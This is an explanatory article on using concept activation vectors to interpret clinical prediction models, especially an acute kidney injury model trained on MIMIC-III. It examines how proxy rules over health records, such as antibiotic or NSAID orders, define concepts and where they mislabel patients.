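# Defining clinical concepts from health records for concept activation vectors

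## Clinical prediction models and explanations by concept

A concept activation vector (CAV) is used to test whether a trained neural network uses an idea that people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or infection in a hospital patient. The user supplies examples with and without the idea, then fits a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique for image classifiers. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a model that predicts acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records (EHRs). These are time-stamped records of patients' tests, vital signs, drugs, procedures and diagnoses.

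### What a prediction model takes in and puts out

The data for the AKI model came from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified dataset centred on intensive care at one Boston hospital. Mincu and colleagues kept 47,296 adult patients and divided each history into one-hour steps. Each step has 70,770 entries, of which 32,170 are numerical, such as blood creatinine level, and 38,600 are on or off, such as whether a particular drug was prescribed. Each numerical entry has an on/off marker for whether it was measured in that hour. Most entries are empty most of the time because hospitals don't run every test every hour, and the researchers did not fill the gaps.

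At each step, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated risk of AKI within the next 48 hours. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.798, which means that if we randomly pick one hour that was followed by AKI and one that was not, the model assigns the higher risk to the first about 80% of the time.

Newer models process the record as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes text. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), each event becomes a short sequence of tokens for its clinical role, its code and, if it has a measured value, the range that value falls in. A drug order and the administration of the drug remain separate events. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of such models, called Comet, on 115 billion events from 118 million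 patients. Comet generates a patient's future events one at a time. Repeating this many times produces a set of simulated futures, from which the user can estimate the probability of, for example, a stroke within three years.

These models differ in size and design, but their inputs are all records of what staff measured, ordered, administered or coded. The models have no other information about the patient's condition.

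### Rankings of input items

The usual way to explain a prediction is to rank the inputs by their influence on it. Occlusion blanks out one input and measures how much the output changes. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. SHAP, probably the best-known technique, assigns each input a share of the prediction.

Mincu and colleagues ran occlusion and gradients on the AKI model and averaged the results over patients and hours. The two top-fifteen lists have very little in common. The top item under occlusion is the presence of an entry for a "Bair hugger", a warming blanket, followed by two entries about nitric oxide gas. The top item under gradients is a vitamin supplement for kidney patients, followed by an intravenous antibiotic. Serum creatinine is on both lists, as the presence of a result on one and as its value on the other. (The paper's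 text also describes serum urea nitrogen as shared, but its table has that item only under occlusion.) Creatinine is an expected result, because doctors define AKI by a rise in it. Some of the disagreement may come from the techniques themselves. Mincu and colleagues warn that nobody has closely studied how these techniques behave on data that is this sparse and mixes numerical and on/off entries.

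Correlation makes clinical features harder to rank, as *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) notes. If ten entries all change with infection, blanking one of them may hardly change the output, because the other nine carry much the same information. Infection can therefore strongly affect the prediction even though none of its signs ranks near the top.

One patient from the AKI study illustrates what a clinician would face. When this patient received antibiotics, the ten features with the highest gradients included vancomycin (an antibiotic), heart rate and respiratory rate, which together might well suggest infection to a doctor. They also included a sedative, two laxatives and an entry about safety measures and the family. The occlusion list for the same moment contained no antibiotics.

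How much this troubles clinicians seems to depend on the setting. Tonekaboni and colleagues used imagined alerts to interview ten doctors in intensive and emergency care at a Toronto children's hospital. The doctors repeatedly asked for the variables behind a prediction, and those in intensive care also wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to it. The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* largely liked SHAP charts, and one was satisfied to find NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, where it should be. But participants also asked for normal ranges and a better view of change over time. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians, in which acceptance of the system's advice was higher with a clinical explanation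 than with results alone or results with SHAP. Acceptance is a limited measure, since an explanation can persuade a doctor and still be wrong about the model.

Rankings work tolerably well when each item already means something to the reader, but they are less useful for a state spread over dozens of items. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) similarly say that methods like SHAP show which inputs mattered but not which concepts the model has learned. Mincu and colleagues suggest using a ranking alongside a concept to see which entries change with it, and do not recommend one kind of explanation over the other.

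### Layers and activations

To ask about a concept, we have to look inside the network. A neural network computes in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using learned weights and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. If layer $l$ has $m$ activations, the input $x$ becomes a point $f_l(x)$ in $m$-dimensional space, and the remaining layers turn that point into the output. Kim and colleagues write $h_{l,k}$ for this remaining computation, where $k$ is the output of interest.

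The AKI model has three recurrent layers of 200 units each. "Recurrent" means that a layer's activations in one hour depend partly on its activations in the hour before, so they can carry information about earlier events. FlatASCEND, the transformer that Sainsbury and colleagues examined, produces 384 numbers at each of the ten points in the network where they took readings. Both models reduce tens of thousands of possible entries to a few hundred numbers, and a single one of those numbers rarely has an obvious clinical meaning.

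The CAV method assumes that an idea may nonetheless correspond to a direction in this space, a weighted combination of activations. Kim and colleagues base this assumption on earlier work in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions. The assumption could fail if a network represents an idea in a more complicated way that no single direction captures.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

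The full procedure is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and it works on a trained network without retraining it. The user starts with a set $P_C$ of examples of a concept $C$, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set $N$ of counterexamples, usually random photographs. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at layer $l$, which gives two sets of points.

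A linear classifier then learns to separate the clouds. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on paper. The CAV, written $v_C^l$, is the vector of length one at right angles to this boundary (its "normal"), pointing towards the concept examples. The classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training gives a first idea of how well the layer separates the concept. In Kim and colleagues' image networks, accuracy for colours was high in every layer, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose in later layers.

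So far the CAV describes only how a layer arranges its examples. To learn whether the output depends on that arrangement, the user takes an input $x$, moves its activations a very small distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV and works out how the score for class $k$ responds:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

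This is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$. The right-hand side gives it as the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. If a layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) for some picture and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. This is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra".

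That figure belongs to one picture. For a statement about the whole class, let $X_k$ be all the inputs with label $k$. The TCAV score is the share of them whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\right]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of inputs in $X_k$, and the term after the summation sign is 1 for an input with positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise. If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a picture with a small positive sensitivity adds as much to the score as one with a large positive sensitivity. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

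Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random counterexamples, and collect a TCAV score from each run. A meaningless direction is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so its scores should average about 0.5 over many runs, even if a single score is far from that. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that here halves the significance threshold to allow for more than one test. This procedure ruled out at least one misleading result, a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

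They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept could be measured independently. The networks were trained on four sets of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each image and a different rate of wrong captions in each set. A network that had learned to rely on captions would lose accuracy on pictures without them, so accuracy on those pictures indicated what each network used. The TCAV scores followed this measure closely. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its influence on the output, for two of the caption error rates and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

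### From pictures to patient records

"Striped" suits this method well because anyone can collect pictures of striped things and check the resulting CAV by looking at pictures. A small collection may be enough. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the network for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. When they sorted pictures of stripes by how closely the activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Those three pictures were enough to show that the CAV apparently reflected what executives wear.

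Their one medical application had the same advantages. The network graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina, and the concepts were signs that an eye doctor can point to in the photographs. For mild disease, the scores were high for a type of aneurysm that belongs to a more severe grade, which was consistent with the network's known error of often grading mild cases as moderate.

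Unlike a visual concept in a photograph, an infection cannot be seen directly in a health record. A record may hold a temperature, a white cell count, an order for a blood culture, an antibiotic and a diagnosis code, but an infected patient may lack any one of these. Surgery can also cause a fever, and surgeons give antibiotics to prevent infection. Hospitals typically enter diagnoses at the end of an admission, as Mincu and colleagues point out, so a code is poor evidence of when an infection began. Mincu and colleagues list the difficulty of defining concepts from real records as a limitation of TCAV. In practice, the user has to write a proxy definition, which is a rule over recorded items that stands in for the condition, and decide which hours of a stay it covers, because an infection may be present for only part of the stay.

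Such a rule affects what the classifier can learn. A patient who meets the rule "received an antibiotic" has a record entry for the antibiotic, which is one of the model's own inputs, whereas a photograph from an image search has no entry that reads "striped". Nafcillin, one of the drugs in Mincu and colleagues' definition, ranks fifth by gradient for their AKI model. A linear classifier might therefore separate the two groups using only that entry's effect on the activations. It might also use the fever and fast pulse that accompany infection, or something else about the patients whom doctors choose to treat, who may be sicker or stay longer. Any of these would yield a CAV with a sensitivity and a score, so it is unclear what the vector represents when a rule over records replaces the pictures.

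## Computing a concept vector from a patient's history

An image network produces one set of activations per layer for a photograph, whereas the AKI model produces one for each hour of a hospital stay, or 120 sets over five days. After using a rule to select the patients who have a concept, the user must also decide which hours to use to train the classifier.

The problem is smaller if the model takes in a whole recording at once. In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues studied a network of this kind that labels electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) as normal or abnormal. They cut concept examples around events that specialists had marked, such as sharp spikes, and computed the original TCAV score. Each recording has one prediction and one sensitivity. The AKI model instead makes a new prediction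 every hour, and Mincu and colleagues wanted to follow a concept through the stay, so they adapted each step of TCAV to a sequence.

### Three ways to build the vector

The method starts with a time window, from $t_{start}$ to $t_{end}$, in which the record shows the course of events the concept describes. For AKI, this could be the 24 hours before the injury. The comparison group consists of windows in which the concept does not appear. A layer's activations in these windows, written $a_t$ for hour $t$, can be turned into training data for the linear classifier in three ways.

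The user can represent each patient by a single point, the activations at the end of the window, $a_{t_{end}}$. This assumes that the end of the patient's course can represent all of it, which is reasonable for a recurrent network because its activations carry information forward from earlier hours. But anything peculiar to the final hour also affects the vector. If every window ends with an abnormal creatinine result, the classifier may learn to recognise mainly that result.

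Using the activations at every step between $t_{start}$ and $t_{end}$ gives the classifier many more examples. In the AKI study, 81 stays provided 81 concept points at the time of injury, and 599 when the researchers sampled the preceding 24 hours. Those 599 points carry less information than 599 independent patients would, because neighbouring hours of one stay are similar. This approach assumes that each step shows an essential part of the pattern. If an infection becomes visible only halfway through the window, the earlier hours are labelled "infected" although they look no different from the comparison group.

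The last option is to train on the difference, $a_{t_{end}}-a_{t_{start}}$, which assumes that the change in activations represents the concept. Subtraction should remove whatever stays constant about a patient, such as a long-standing disease, if the network represents it the same way at both times. However, it also combines the noise in both activations and misses any condition that was already fully present at the start of the window.

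Mincu and colleagues test the classifier before using its vector, whichever data they train it on. They resample the data 100 times and shuffle the concept labels ten times per resample, which gives 1,000 classifiers trained on meaningless labels. The CAV passes if its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two groups) and its area under the curve both exceed the shuffled results at p < 0.05. They then apply the classifier to hours outside the window. Good accuracy there suggests that the network represents the concept similarly throughout the stay.

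A CAV that passes indicates that the network encodes the concept. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the sensitivity is needed to determine whether the network also uses it. For a patient whose condition changes by the hour, a doctor would also want to know whether the concept is present now.

### Presence and sensitivity

The presence score, tCA, compares a patient's activations with the CAV:

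$$tCA_C(x_t)=\frac{a_t\cdot v_C}{\lVert a_t\rVert}$$

Because $v_C$ has length one, this is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from 1, when the activations point exactly along the CAV, through 0 at right angles, to −1 in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues used the same measure to sort their pictures of stripes. For patients, Mincu and colleagues replace the activations with their change over a fixed lag $dt$:

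$$tCA_C^{\Delta}(x_t)=\frac{(a_t-a_{t-dt})\cdot v_C}{\lVert a_t-a_{t-dt}\rVert}$$

They use this second version throughout, with a lag of 24 hours for the hospital data, because it suits conditions that develop or get worse. It also avoids a problem with the first version, in which activations can have a positive cosine with the CAV and still lie on the comparison group's side, because the classifier's boundary need not pass through the origin. The second version measures only the direction of movement, so the position of the boundary doesn't matter.

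Conceptual sensitivity, CS, is the directional derivative from the original method, computed afresh at each hour:

$$CS_{C,l,t}=\nabla h(f_l(x_t))\cdot v_C$$

Here the output of $h$ is the predicted risk. Mincu and colleagues describe this calculation as a cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient, which is not quite right. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$\nabla h\cdot v_C=\lVert\nabla h\rVert\cos\theta$$

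and the two agree only when the gradient has length one. In general CS is a rate, the change in predicted risk per unit of movement along the CAV, and it has no fixed maximum. Several of the same researchers put this correctly a little later. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, call CS "not a normalized quantity" and give this as the reason why the TCAV score counts only signs.

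CS also covers only the prediction made in the same hour, although in a recurrent network a change to the activations at noon would affect those at one o'clock too.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Over the lag, a patient's activations move from (1, 0) to (2, 2). The change is (1, 2), whose length is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Its dot product with the CAV is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The presence score is therefore 2.2 / 2.24, or about 0.98, which means the activations moved almost exactly in the direction of the concept.

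If the gradient of the risk at the new position is (0.5, −0.25), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.1. The risk rises fastest along the gradient, at a rate equal to the gradient's length, about 0.56. A step along the CAV has less than a fifth of that effect (the true cosine is 0.1 / 0.56, or about 0.18), so the prediction barely depends on the concept even though the concept is strongly present.

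The patient's actual move, (1, 2), has even less effect. Its dot product with the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so at this gradient the whole move would leave the risk unchanged. The part of the move along the CAV adds 2.2 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the part at right angles to it subtracts the same amount. CS describes the effect of a hypothetical step in the concept direction alone, not what the patient's own change did to the prediction.

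The opposite can also happen. If the activations move by (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the CAV, the presence score is 0. With a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the sensitivity is 0.5. The model would respond strongly to the concept, but this patient's activations don't move towards it.

A presence score of 0.3 could be large in a layer of 200 units, even though it would look small in a two-dimensional example. In such a layer, two directions picked at random are nearly always close to a right angle, and their cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.07. Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, so Mincu and colleagues compare a patient's scores with those from CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

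### Saturation

Both scores respond mainly to transitions and can become uninformative when a patient's state is steady.

CS depends on the last step of the network, which converts an unbounded number, the logit, into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a risk of 0.5 but 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Kim and colleagues differentiate the logit, but Mincu and colleagues differentiate the probability, which multiplies the result by this slope. If a step along the CAV raises the logit at a rate of 0.4, CS is 0.1 for a patient at a risk of 0.5 and only 0.004 for a patient at 0.99 or 0.01. A low CS can therefore mean either that the model makes little use of the concept or that it is nearly certain of its prediction. The slope is always positive, so it doesn't change the sign of CS or the original TCAV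 score, which depends only on that sign.

The presence score saturates because of the lag. Suppose an infection begins at hour 40 and the lag is 24 hours. From hour 40 to hour 63, each infected hour is compared with an uninfected one. From hour 64 onwards, both hours fall within the infection, so their difference no longer includes its onset. The direction of the difference then depends on whatever else is changing, and dividing by its length gives a tiny change as much weight as a large one. A patient who has been ill for three days may therefore score no higher than someone who was never infected.

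For this reason, Mincu and colleagues suggest that both scores may be best suited to alerts, where the doctor wants an explanation when the risk crosses a threshold. They also see a need to extend CS to relate a change in the concept to a change in the prediction, and point to a technique from *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019).

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a patient with a temperature of 102°F. A slightly higher or lower temperature may hardly change the risk, so the gradient at 102°F is close to zero. But if the temperature was 98°F at the doctor's last visit, the values in between include the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk may change sharply. Their method, temporal integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from the old values to the new ones. The path starts from a version of the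 record in which nothing has changed since the last visit. For readings of 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 taken hourly from noon, and a visit at 1:30, that version is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The method keeps the measurement times and replaces only the results.

Schrouff and colleagues apply the same idea to concepts. They point out that a high sensitivity may go with a rise in the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity adds up the slope between a baseline and the patient's actual activations. One of their baselines, $a'=a-\lambda v_C$, removes an amount $\lambda$ of the concept, and with it the score reduces to a simple difference:

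$$ICS_C(a,a')=h(a)-h(a')$$

Suppose the logit is 3 and removing three units of the concept brings it to 0. The risk falls from about 0.95 to 0.5, a difference of 0.45, while CS at the patient's actual position is only about 0.045. The larger figure depends on $\lambda$, though, and a different baseline would change it.

### A test with a known answer

The true role of infection in the AKI model is unknown, so Mincu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which they had set each concept's role themselves. They generated 10,000 series of 100 steps, with ten numerical features of random noise. Two concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each affect a separate set of five features, and each is present in about half of the series. When a concept is present, it begins at a random "change point", after which a regular wave appears in its five features and its label, $y_1$ or $y_2$, switches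 on.

They trained a recurrent network with three layers of 64 units to predict both labels at every step, and it was right 95.34% of the time on 1,000 new series. For each concept and layer, they built CAVs from 100 examples, using windows that ran from the change point to 25 steps after it. They used only series on which the network was at least 80% accurate, to make sure it could identify the concepts.

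The table gives each classifier's balanced accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. The first figure is for steps held back during training, and the second is for all steps of 500 other series.

| Concept and layer | End of window | Every step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$, layer 0 | 93.5 / 85.1 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 71.4 / 81.1 |
| $C_1$, layer 1 | 94.3 / 90.3 | 89.1 / 89.4 | 73.0* / 83.0 |
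| $C_1$, layer 2 | 95.5 / 92.5 | 91.6 / 90.5 | 76.4 / 83.2 |
| $C_2$, layer 0 | 85.3 / 83.4 | 91.8 / 86.7 | 70.0 / 76.4 |
| $C_2$, layer 1 | 89.9 / 91.0 | 91.2 / 89.2 | 72.3* / 84.4 |
| $C_2$, layer 2 | 92.2 / 91.2 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 74.2* / 82.4 |

*Not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Vectors built from differences did clearly worse than the others. The main text describes all three methods as producing significant CAVs, but the supplement marks three of the six difference-based CAVs as non-significant after correction. The other two methods performed similarly here, both averaging about 89% on the 500 other series. Training on every step gave more even results across concepts and layers, perhaps because it used about 25 times as many points. Mincu and colleagues chose it for the rest of the analysis, and it also transferred best to other hours on hospital data. They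 add that the simplicity of the data and the strength of the network may partly explain the good results outside the window.

For the scores, they aligned all the series so that the change point fell at step 50, and used a lag of 25 steps. The average presence score was negative while the concept was absent and rose sharply to positive values at step 50. The negative values are unexpected, because a measure of change should stay near zero while nothing is happening. They may mean that the activations drift away from the concept as uneventful steps accumulate.

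Sensitivity also behaved as expected. For label $y_2$, the scores for $C_1$ stayed close to zero at every step and only those for $C_2$ moved away from it; the reverse held for $y_1$. This is the most useful result of the test, because the network encodes both concepts in the same layers and CS still distinguished the one relevant to each label. CS for the relevant concept was low before the change point and became positive when the concept appeared. Mincu and colleagues attribute the low values to the concept's absence, but they also state, correctly, that CS cannot show whether a concept is present. Saturation is a likelier explanation, because before the change point an accurate network predicts a probability near 0, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

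### What the artificial series leave out

In this dataset, each label is on exactly when its concept is present, so a network trained to predict $y_1$ is trained to detect $C_1$, and the CAV for $C_1$ may be little more than the direction of the network's own output. Infection is much less closely tied to AKI. Many infected patients keep healthy kidneys, and many kidney injuries have other causes, so a model may predict AKI quite well without any clear direction for infection. The test shows that the method can find a concept the network had to learn, but not how often it would find one the network had only partly learned, or produce a convincing vector for one it had not learned at all.

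The two concepts also share no features, whereas in patients a fast pulse may accompany infection, blood loss or pain. The published code can generate both concepts that share features and labels that depend on several concepts, but the reported results come from the simplest arrangement.

In hospital records, the decision to measure something is itself informative, unlike in the artificial data, where every feature has a value at every step. Hardt and colleagues note that a test result often exists because a clinician was worried enough to order the test. They describe a patient whose lung volume per breath of 500 ml was associated with high risk, although that value is normal. Staff take this measurement only when a patient has a breathing tube, and such patients are generally at higher risk. The association remained when the researchers compared only patients with tubes, because doctors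 more often set the ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, in serious cases. A CAV trained on such records could reflect doctors' decisions as easily as patients' condition.

Mincu and colleagues added each concept to the artificial series themselves, so they knew which series contained it and when it began. Because they did not need a recorded item, such as a prescription, to choose the two groups, their test does not show what a CAV built from such an item would represent.

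## Turning a clinical idea into a rule over the record

The hospital data had no concepts inserted at known hours, so Mincu and colleagues took clinical advice and wrote rules that select patients by what staff recorded. Epidemiologists call such rules computable phenotypes and use them to count cases of a disease in databases too large to read. They have often checked the results against patients' charts, so there is good evidence on how accurately a rule can identify a condition.

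### The records and the four rules

The rules apply to the same hourly MIMIC-III records that the AKI model uses. Mincu and colleagues left out the free-text notes. They assigned 80% of patients to training, 10% to validation and 10% to the final test.

It is not entirely clear which version of the model they then examined. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare outcomes, is 0.491 in the main text and 0.446 in the supplement. The type of recurrent unit also differs between the two. The separate figures for women (0.595) and men (0.581) are higher than either value.

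They wrote rules for four concepts:

| Concept | Concept group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AKI | Normal kidney function, then AKI of stage 2 in the same admission; the window ends at stage 2 | No recorded AKI and at least one normal creatinine result; the window ends at a random hour |
| Nephrotoxicity | Normal kidney function, then a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), then AKI of any stage | Normal kidney function, then AKI of any stage, with no NSAID beforehand |
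| Antibiotics | "Similar" to nephrotoxicity, with a listed antibiotic in place of the NSAID | "Similar" to nephrotoxicity, so presumably AKI with no listed antibiotic beforehand |
| Sex | Women's admissions, up to an episode of AKI | Men's admissions, up to an episode of AKI |

The sex rule uses a single attribute. The antibiotic list is a multi-item definition, because any drug on it qualifies a patient. The AKI rule describes a trajectory, because a patient qualifies only when a normal creatinine result is followed by a high enough one. The nephrotoxicity rule combines a drug list with a trajectory, and the antibiotic rule may do the same.

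As a result, the "antibiotics" concept covers only patients with normal kidneys who received an antibiotic and then developed AKI. Infected patients whose kidneys stayed healthy are in neither group, so the vector may describe infection that precedes kidney injury and fit other infections badly.

The time window narrows the concept further. For the antibiotic results, the classifier trains on data from the 24 hours before AKI, regardless of when the patient received the drug. If a patient started an antibiotic on day two and developed AKI on day six, the training data come from days five and six, when the infection may already have cleared.

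### From kidney injury to a creatinine result

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine from the blood. Acute kidney injury (AKI) slows this removal, so creatinine builds up. Once someone orders a blood test and the laboratory reports a value, the rule compares it with an earlier one. The thresholds come from KDIGO, an international guideline group. The rule counts AKI when creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days. Stage 2 begins at twice the baseline and stage 3 at three times. Urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for six hours also counts as AKI, regardless of the creatinine level.

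A rule based on creatinine can mislabel patients for several reasons. Creatinine rises some time after the kidney injury and also varies with fluids, nutrition and muscle mass. The rule also needs a baseline, which hospitals often lack for emergency patients. If a patient's creatinine is usually 0.8 mg/dl and is 1.7 on arrival, it has already more than doubled, but a rule that uses the first hospital result as the baseline will miss that rise.

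In *Different applications of the KDIGO criteria for AKI lead to different incidences*, Wiersema, Jukarainen and colleagues (2020) applied the criteria in 30 ways to the same 1,010 intensive care patients, only 44% of whom had a known baseline creatinine. The share classified as having AKI ranged from 28% to 75%. The method of filling in a missing baseline changed this share by up to 15 percentage points, and the method of handling urine output changed it by up to 35.

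Mincu and colleagues use creatinine alone. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (Lyu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding the urine criterion raised the share of patients with AKI in a Swiss intensive care dataset from about 17% to about 52%. If the rule behaved the same way in Mincu and colleagues' data, about 42% of the patients with "no recorded AKI" (35 of every 83) would have AKI under the full definition. The true share is probably smaller, because staff do not always record urine output and a missed entry can look like a patient who has stopped producing urine. Even so, the comparison group for AKI could contain many patients with failing kidneys.

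Even a team that applies the full criteria has to add its own rules. Lyu and colleagues merged AKI episodes less than 24 hours apart and dropped those shorter than four hours. They also used the lowest creatinine of the whole stay as the baseline, so a low result on Friday can retroactively make Tuesday's value count as AKI.

The stage 2 requirement helps a CAV by excluding patients who barely cross the threshold. The concept is circular by design, since the same criteria define both the concept and the outcome the model predicts. Mincu and colleagues included it to check that the method works at all on real data.

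### From an anti-inflammatory drug to "nephrotoxicity"

Nephrotoxicity is kidney damage caused by a drug or poison, and these records have no entry for it. Mincu and colleagues chose one class of drugs that can cause it, the NSAIDs, which include naproxen and ketorolac. They took the list from the US Food and Drug Administration's drug classes and added rofecoxib and valdecoxib, two older drugs no longer on it. They left out aspirin to avoid calculating doses.

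In a typical sequence, a doctor judges that an NSAID is safe enough for a patient in pain and orders it, and a nurse gives it. The drug may then reduce blood flow within the kidney, and creatinine may rise. The record contains the order and the rise. The rule shows only that the order came before the rise, and Mincu and colleagues say they don't know whether the drug caused the injury.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients given an NSAID would have developed AKI anyway, and that the drug injures two more. The rule would then select 22 patients, but the drug would have caused the injury in only two of them. The rest would have AKI from another cause, such as surgery, low blood pressure or infection. The paper gives no minimum dose or maximum interval between drug and injury, either of which might raise the share of cases caused by the drug.

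Doctors also tend to avoid giving NSAIDs to patients whose kidney function already concerns them, so patients who receive these drugs may differ from other patients before treatment. Timing creates another difference between the groups. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes "immortal time bias", which arises because treated patients must, by definition, have survived until treatment. Here, an NSAID patient must have stayed free of AKI until receiving the drug, whereas a comparison patient could develop AKI within hours of arrival. Mincu and colleagues reduce this difference by matching patients on the time from admission to AKI.

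Diagnosis codes would not solve the problem. *Optimizing administrative datasets to examine acute kidney injury*, a consensus statement by kidney specialists, reports that administrative data detected only 21–23% of drug-related AKI in children who had daily creatinine tests.

### From an antibiotic to infection

Mincu and colleagues use antibiotics as a sign of bacterial infection, and infection as a stand-in for sepsis, a known risk factor for AKI. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Both inferences are weak, because many patients on antibiotics have no infection, and many with an infection, such as a simple urinary one, never develop sepsis.

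The choice of drugs affects the first link. The main text mentions 18 antimicrobial agents, but the supplement lists 36 in two columns of 18, which may explain the smaller number. Anyone rebuilding the group would have to guess which list the researchers used.

Several of the 36 drugs have common uses that have little to do with sepsis. Surgeons give cefazolin before an operation to prevent infection. Doctors give atovaquone and Bactrim to people with weak immune systems to prevent a type of pneumonia. Isoniazid, ethambutol, pyrazinamide and rifampin treat tuberculosis, usually for months. Low doses of erythromycin make the stomach empty faster, which helps with tube feeding. The published rule gives all of these the same weight as meropenem given to a patient in septic shock.

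Some of the drugs also affect the outcome directly. Gentamicin, tobramycin, amikacin, colistin and vancomycin can all damage the kidneys. Trimethoprim, one of the two drugs in Bactrim, raises creatinine by blocking its passage into the urine, even when kidney filtration is unchanged. Intravenous Bactrim ranks second by gradient for the AKI model. A rise in creatinine after an antibiotic may therefore reflect sepsis, kidney damage from the drug or trimethoprim's effect on creatinine alone. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the resulting vector tracks the drug or the disease.

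The rule also misses patients who have an infection but no antibiotic in their record. Viral and fungal infections need other drugs, and clinicians don't prescribe antibiotics for a bacterial infection until they suspect one. Mincu and colleagues do not report how many of their patients given antibiotics had an infection, although they planned to check individual records and notes.

### How accurate such rules are

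Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) describe a rule's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule selects. PPV is the share of selected patients who have the condition. When the selected patients form the concept group for a CAV, PPV is the share of that group who belong in it.

Sepsis has been a common test case. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compares diagnosis codes with doctors' reviews of 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals. *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality* includes a similar comparison for 958 admissions and adds blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. For AKI, *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* (Sato, Okada and colleagues, 2026) compares codes with creatinine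 results for 7,374 surgical patients in Japan.

| Rule | Condition | Sensitivity | PPV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for severe sepsis | Severe sepsis | 34.4% | 83.3% | Schwarzkopf and colleagues |
| Any sepsis code plus a code for organ failure | Severe sepsis | 40.5% | 74.0% | Schwarzkopf and colleagues |
| Any infection code plus a code for organ failure | Severe sepsis | 72.7% | 35.0% | Schwarzkopf and colleagues |
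| Blood culture taken | Sepsis | 66.0% | 47.8% | *Performance of bedside tools* |
| Positive blood culture | Sepsis | 7.5% | 61.9% | *Performance of bedside tools* |
| Code for AKI | AKI by creatinine | 4.1% | 77.1% | Sato and colleagues |

Broader rules find more patients with the condition but also select more patients without it. A rule based on blood cultures is perhaps the closest comparison to the antibiotic rule, since doctors order both cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection. Fewer than half of the patients who had a culture had sepsis. If the antibiotic rule did about as well, about half of its concept group would lack the condition Mincu and colleagues had in mind.

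A CAV needs only some good examples of a concept, so a rule with low sensitivity may still find enough. The patients it misses can end up in the comparison group, but they do limited damage if that group is drawn from the whole hospital. Only about 2% of the German patients without a severe sepsis code had severe sepsis, though the share would be higher among intensive care patients with AKI. The greater risk is that the patients the rule finds are unlike those it misses.

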